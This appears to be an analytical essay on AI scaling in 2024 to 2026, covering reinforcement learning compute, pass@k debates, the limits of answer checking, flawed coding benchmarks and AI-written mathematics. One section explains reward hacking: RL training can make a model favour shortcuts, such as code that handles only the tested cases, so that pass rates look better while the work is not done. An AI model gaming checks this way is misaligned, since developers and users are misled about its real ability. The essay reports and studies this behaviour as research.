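| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first increases in reinforcement learning add little to total training compute. After reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025, and Beam, the open model described earlier, went past it in 2026. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold, and that an improvement equal to one more GPT generation would take another millionfold increase. He allowed for one more jump beyond GPT-5 and expected further scaling after that to require large increases in total compute.

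### How long the cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes both of Ord's main numbers. The 10,000-fold estimate comes from a few points on graphs without numbers, all from one company. Reinforcement learning methods also differ a lot. In one study of smaller training runs, a better method produced more than twice the slope of a common alternative. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a tiny part of the total cost.

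Epoch AI's second objection is that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly, very roughly by a factor of five to ten a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months. If costs fell by a factor of five to ten a year, they would offset the thirtyfold increase from Ord's longer answers in one and a half to two years.

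Ord's earlier estimate shows how hard these costs are to predict. In December 2024, a preview of o3 was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560. Paying a person to solve a puzzle costs about $5. Ord expected costs to fall by a factor of four each year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. A year after the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger. This was about 390 times less than the $4,560 for o3, a reduction that would have taken more than four years at Ord's rate.

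It probably overstates the usual pace, though. The o3 preview's last 12 points came from spending 172 times as much, so even a modest improvement in the underlying model could eliminate most of that expense. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

Falling costs don't fully answer Ord, because he is mainly concerned with the best models available at any time, and anyone who always wants the newest ability keeps paying the high initial price. But part of that price comes from using the models for larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from completing a larger one, which would also cost more with human workers. In *AI's capability improvements haven't*, Redwood Research estimates that the best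 models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. On that measure, cost isn't yet limiting progress.

### The return to pretraining

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning can't remain almost free, but concludes that pretraining will become attractive again once tripling reinforcement learning costs about as much as tripling the whole training budget. In September 2025, it therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued similarly on X that pretraining would become more attractive once the returns to reasoning diminished.

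When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that better pretraining had contributed to the model and that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Most of the 2024 reports lacked a direct statement like this from someone with access to the results, but Vinyals also had a product to promote. Better pretraining can mean cleaner data or a better architecture as well as more computation. Without a comparison that changes only the amount of computation, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale.

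The Llama 3 comparison comes closest to such a test, but it extends only to GPT-4.5. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 operations before 2027. A model of that size could still disappoint, but the slowdown of 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence that it would, because developers had neither the spare chips nor much financial reason to train one.

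## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens them, 2025 to 2026

As developers moved computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, researchers began to argue about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only helps a model find answers it could already produce. If it adds abilities, progress could continue after pretraining stalls. Otherwise, pretraining sets the limit for reasoning models, and a plateau in pretraining would eventually stop their progress too.

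### How a model learns from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, say eight. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, r, of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
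3. The training program scores each answer against its group: A = (r − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every answer scores 0 and training reinforces none of them.

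A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails every attempt in 85% of groups of eight. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it learns nothing from 99.9% of groups. It gets no signal from a problem it never solves, unless it first improves by training on other problems.

### More attempts favour the base model

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

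pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 99.4%. A model that nearly always fails a problem may therefore still be able to solve it.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
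|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is 15 times as likely to be right on its first attempt, but it has lost problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The tests covered maths, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The maths models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem.

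They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME maths competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models find correct reasoning more often but doesn't give them new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, raised pass@k, the share of problems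 solved at least once in k attempts, at every k they tested.

The paper's own figures show that the loss of breadth isn't inevitable. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three left pass@256 on the test problems level with the base model or slightly above it. The 450-step run used 128 problems per step, so by the end the model had seen each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Its pass@1 had risen much further on those problems than on the test problems, which suggests it was partly memorising them.

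Even if the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, RLVR is still far from that limit. The trained model solved 28% of the test problems on its first attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Closing that gap would more than double the trained model's score without any new ability.

A later replication found the same crossover, but it is weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a test on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The report calls the result decisive, but the pass@64 scores correspond to solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

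### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get a maths problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 maths problems and used another model to judge the reasoning. The base model caught up when only the answer had to be right, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k (the number of attempts per problem) up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems,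 which came out after the base model's training data ended.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution in five of six clear cases. The base model therefore wasn't only guessing, but six problems are too few to show how often it guessed. Wen and colleagues had far more cases, but they relied on a model's judgements and checked only some of them by hand.

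By the stricter measure, training made only a small difference on two easier benchmarks and produced no gain on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike the training problems. But Wen and colleagues found that further RLVR raised pass@k for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. Guessing can't explain that result, because the code has to pass a set of tests.

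They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average score of the sound attempts is:

(1 − q)(α − β)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β and some attempts succeed, training makes sound reasoning more common. The effect is weaker when answers are easy to guess, because β is then closer to α. For example, nonsensical reasoning is rewarded half the time on a yes-or-no question.

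### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Liu and colleagues replied to the pessimists in 2025 with ProRL, a method that trains for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too narrow a range of problems. The 450-step run doesn't refute this, because it reused the same 2,000 maths problems throughout.

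Nobody outside the developer knows what text a commercial model was pretrained on, so a skill that seems to come from reinforcement learning may have been learned in pretraining. Several researchers have avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) at different levels of difficulty (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025).

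On problems of the length covered in pretraining, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems beyond the pretraining range. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14-operation range the model's "edge of competence". They think it explains the conflicting results, since standard maths and coding tests resemble pretraining data.

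Abdulsalam and colleagues studied what a model learns when it surpasses its base model. They pretrained a model on a puzzle that involves shortening a string of letters by fixed rules. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model had to reduce each string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

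The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine several rules, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". It learned these shortcuts from easier problems, and they carried over to problems harder than any in its training. A model can therefore learn to solve problems that would have given it no reward at the start.

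Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate only its own correct solutions, which worked less well. This copy improved faster at first, then levelled off. A solution can reach the correct answer despite an invalid step, and imitation teaches the model that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it makes steps less probable if they appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

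The base model already knew every rule, and with a larger token limit it might have solved the hard problems the slow way. Training gave it a quicker method built from familiar steps. But much of human expertise also consists of such methods. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, learned to simplify logic circuits.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on tasks that combine simple skills. Some of the models could perform every skill reliably but learned nothing from RLVR, because they never happened to produce a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on worked examples, they began to produce complete solutions, and RLVR then brought large gains.

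### What pass@k cannot settle

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same training can widen the range of problems a model can solve on one task and narrow it on another. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems. Pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, fell on most maths tests but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. On programming contests, it rose or fell depending on whether they had added 5,000 coding problems to the training set.

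They also sorted the answers by strategy. After training, the model used fewer strategies per problem, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. This doesn't prove that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

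A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has added an ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

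The claim that the base model already contains every solution is almost certain to be true if taken literally, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. The claim matters only if it refers to solutions that the base model produces in a practical number of attempts. The controlled experiments refute that version as a general rule, although it still describes many results on standard maths tests. None of these experiments used a model as large as those of the leading laboratories.

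For agents, the early evidence favours new abilities. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could use its tools in each. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the maths result. They reason that many short attempts can't replace one long attempt in which each action builds on earlier results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found gains, which came mainly from trained agents continuing for longer and recovering from errors, rather than from consistently better individual steps. When agents were allowed fewer actions, the advantage shrank or reversed.

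### Scaling curves with a ceiling

Whatever RLVR adds, developers want to know how much more they would get by paying for more of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve describes the gains better than the power laws used for pretraining:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that pass the check, and R₀ is its starting value.
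- C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling that R approaches.
- C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B determines how steep the curve is.

For example, take a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1:

| Computation, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% |
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% |
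| 100 | 59.6% |

The first two tenfold increases each add 16.4 points, and the third adds 3.2. A developer who stopped at 10 would have seen a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like the one OpenAI published for o1, and might have expected it to continue.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to step 350, almost doubling the computation. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both fits predicted maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

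A ceiling for one training recipe doesn't imply a ceiling for reinforcement learning. The ceiling, A, is a property of a particular model trained in a particular way on particular problems. Khatri and colleagues, whose whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, measured it on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training set. A different recipe or a bigger model can raise it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and later updated, reports that a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

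The curves imply that scaling up an unchanged recipe eventually stops helping. Further progress then requires better recipes, new problems or stronger base models, and stronger base models depend on pretraining. In experiments with chess puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models of the same size did better with more pretraining, and kept their lead after learning from worked examples, the step before reinforcement learning. A plateau in pretraining would therefore remove one way to raise the ceiling, but better recipes and new problems could still raise it.

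### How much one attempt can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, Ord argues that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. In RLVR, it writes a whole answer and finds out only whether the answer passed. If it passes with probability p, the result carries this many bits of information on average:

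H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail check yields 1 bit of information when the chance of passing is 50%, but only 0.14 bits when it is 2%. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. Chinchilla's loss of 2.8 bits per token is about 28,000 times as much. An agent that produces a million tokens before a single check would learn a hundredth as much per token as one checked after 10,000.

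Not all bits are equally useful, though. Much of the information in pretraining text concerns the choice of words, while a reward measures whether the model did what its developers wanted. A constant disadvantage in bits would mean that every level of ability takes more training, but each improvement would be harder than the last only if the yield of information kept falling during training.

It may well keep falling, because attempts get longer as models improve. If attempts become ten times as long, a hundred times the computation produces only ten times as many of them. Developers can get more from each attempt by also rewarding correct intermediate steps, but only if a program can check those steps. Rewarding them improved the reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

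### When growth in computation has to slow

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, estimated that if the computation used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put typical reasoning stages at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, while the largest training runs exceeded 10^26. From the upper figure, two or three tenfold increases would close the gap. xAI seems to have closed it with Grok 4 by July 2025.

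If growth in computation slows from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, the number of tenfold increases per year falls from three to 0.6. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, as on the straight part of the curve, the yearly gain from extra computation falls to a fifth of what it was. Progress from this source would then slow markedly even without a ceiling, and developers could avoid the slowdown only by getting more out of the same computation.

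## How far answers can be checked, 2024 to 2026

New problems can extend what models learn through reinforcement learning only if developers can check the answers. According to the verification argument, AI will improve quickly where checking is cheap and exact, as in mathematics, programming and games, and will stall where checking is slow, expensive or open to dispute. A court may take years to rule on a legal strategy, and managers may never agree on whether a reorganisation helped. If the argument is right, models could outperform every mathematician and still be mediocre at much of the work employers pay for.

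### What makes an answer easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
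- It is easy to rank solutions by quality, not just to pass or fail them.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and thorough tests make a programming problem easy to check.

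Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. He thinks AI will be much better at some tasks than others, but he doesn't predict a stall on the tasks that don't meet the conditions. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, nearly all of which met the first four conditions. He also notes that a benchmark that was hard to score would have been unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore leave out tasks that are hard to check, so we can't use them to measure how much slower progress has been on those tasks.

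### When a checker accepts wrong answers

Most checks are neither exact nor useless. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts are right, and that the checker accepts all of these but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then:

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If 1% of attempts are right (p) and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (f), 10,000 attempts include 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 100 right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong.

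| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if f = 0.1% | If f = 1% | If f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

More attempts don't change these percentages. In the example, the checker accepts about one attempt in 50, so a model that makes thousands of attempts will almost certainly get an answer accepted, but that answer is still as likely to be wrong as right. Running the same tests again doesn't help either, because they give the same result. A different check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's mistakes. If it also accepted 1% of wrong answers, about 99% of the answers that passed both checks would be right.

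In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often wrong solutions pass tests on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They had models write many solutions to each task, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them through much more thorough tests. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

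Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. For some of these models, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts. The share of wrong answers also grew with more attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and the remaining tasks were those where a wrong solution was most likely to be accepted.

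Accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than accepting a right one does good. If the harm is four times the benefit, using the accepted answers is worthwhile only when more than 80% of them are right. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computation was free.

This limit applies to running the same model repeatedly. With a better model, more of the answers accepted by the same checker are correct. If a checker accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, raising the model's rate of correct answers from 1% to 10% increases the share of accepted answers that are correct from 50% to 92%. Exact checkers have no such limit, since a program that verifies formal proofs can check millions of wrong proofs without accepting any.

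### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and hidden tests check whether its change works. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

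Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct solutions, the opposite of the problem Stroebl and colleagues studied. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention.

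A test that rejects some right answers mostly wastes attempts when a model can keep trying, but on a benchmark it lowers the highest score a good model can get. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are flawed, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The flawed tests partly explain why progress appeared to slow in the previous six months, when the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

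Models can also pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some of the tests accept wrong answers because they are too weak to catch incomplete work. AI agents supervised by a researcher found this to be the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks, and human engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

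The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged only 66% of the tasks sound, so at least 14 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests can explain at most 9.4 of those points. For the rest, the model must have guessed the missing details, worked them out from the surrounding code, or reproduced the original fix from its training data.

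Code written by AI can pass good tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed some of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had used them all. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

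If AI improves mainly at what developers can check automatically, the maintainers' acceptance rate should have risen more slowly than the test scores. It rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, but the margin of error is large and the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date. METR also found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Either the improvement carried over from other training or Anthropic found another way to reward good code. Unlike human programmers, the models in the study couldn't respond to reviewers' comments, so better instructions or feedback might fix many of the faults.

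### Passing the check without doing the task

A flawed check does more damage in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning makes whatever passes more common. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time, and those attempts pass 40% of the time. In the other 1% of attempts it takes a shortcut, such as writing code that handles only the cases in the tests, and shortcuts pass 95% of the time. Under the scoring rule from the previous section, shortcuts score +1.11 on average and honest attempts score −0.01, so training keeps making shortcuts more common as long as they pass more often than honest attempts.

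Training can teach a model to exploit a checker's flaws even if the model finds a shortcut only occasionally and by accident. The pass rate rises as the model uses the shortcut more often, so a developer who looks only at the pass rate will think the model is improving. Rerunning a model doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but training it against the same checker can increase that share.

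Developers can respond by adding tests that the model hasn't trained on, using a second kind of check, or having people read a sample of the work. Each makes checking slower or more expensive. That brings back the original difficulty, since developers can train models most intensively against the cheapest checks.

### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks have no answer key, but experts can often say what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues turned such criteria into a reward for medical and scientific questions. Each question gets its own checklist, and another model judges which items the answer satisfies. In the simplest version, the reward is:

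r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the importance of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a question about chest pain, advice to seek emergency care might count for five points and a clear explanation for one. An answer with only the explanation would get a reward of 1/6.

The first version of the paper reported a relative improvement of up to 28% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, over using a judge that gave each answer one overall mark. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge. The result shows that models can learn to meet such criteria on new questions, which is useful, but only a clinical trial could show whether patients would be healthier.

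A rubric makes judgements more consistent but doesn't make them correct. If its criteria omit something important, training won't reward the model for including it. The model will also learn to write confident prose if the judge gives such prose high scores regardless of its accuracy. The table of imperfect checkers applies here too, and a model judge may well accept more than 1% of wrong answers.

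Leading developers use reinforcement learning on such judgements anyway, not only on tasks with exact checks. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas including mathematics, coding and following instructions, using reward models tailored to each area's criteria for success. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. These rewards can guide training, but they may not be good enough to keep improving a model indefinitely.

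### Checking proofs with models and with Lean

Mathematical proofs fall between maths problems with an answer key and open-ended essays in how easily they can be checked. Mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is valid, but checking one can take an expert days.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. DeepSeek trained the checker on proofs that experts had graded, and trained another model to judge whether the faults the checker reported were real. A third model wrote proofs, and its reward depended on the checker's grade and on how accurately it had assessed its own work. The third model could therefore earn a higher reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before submitting a proof. With a lot of inference compute, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for university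 students.

This is good evidence that training can work when the checker is a fallible model. It is weaker evidence that such training would work in law or management, because proofs still meet Wei's first condition, agreement on what counts as a good solution.

The alternative is to write the proof as code that Lean, the automatic proof checker, can verify. Lean comes as close as anything to a checker with f = 0. Writing proofs this way used to be impractical for most research, because people had to translate each proof by hand and Lean lacked the definitions that many fields rely on. Models now do much of this work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom had its agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, into Lean. About 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of code, or roughly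 2,000 lines per page.

Axiom's work suggests that AI can enlarge the set of checkable tasks, at least where people already agree on the rules. The verification argument is usually made as if that set were fixed.

Lean checks only the statement that someone has written in Lean, though, which may not be the one in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its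 models may have produced two different proofs.

Lean can't check whether a result matters or is new, either. OpenAI's manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. The outside experts who assessed it mainly confirmed that the Lean code matched the written claims, according to the critical blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The post objects to OpenAI's description of the work as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. Earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that it had only found solutions that others had already published, and those proofs could have passed any formal check.

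### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems with answers that a program can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between the two results, so the tests differ slightly, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the increase. The increase fits what Wei's law predicts for problems with exact, instant checks.

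Research is harder to score. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that require full proofs, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By August it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reported results on problems that had been open for years. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

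On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 maths manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had turned to open problems because its models had saturated its existing maths benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

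OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

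The unformalised results deserve caution because even a small rate of checking errors can leave many wrong proofs among those published. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 families suggest that the model solved perhaps one problem in ten, though the true rate could be higher if OpenAI left out many minor results. If one attempt in ten was right and informal checking let through 1% of wrong proofs, about 8% of the published results would be wrong. If it let through 5%, about 31% would be wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rates, and Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

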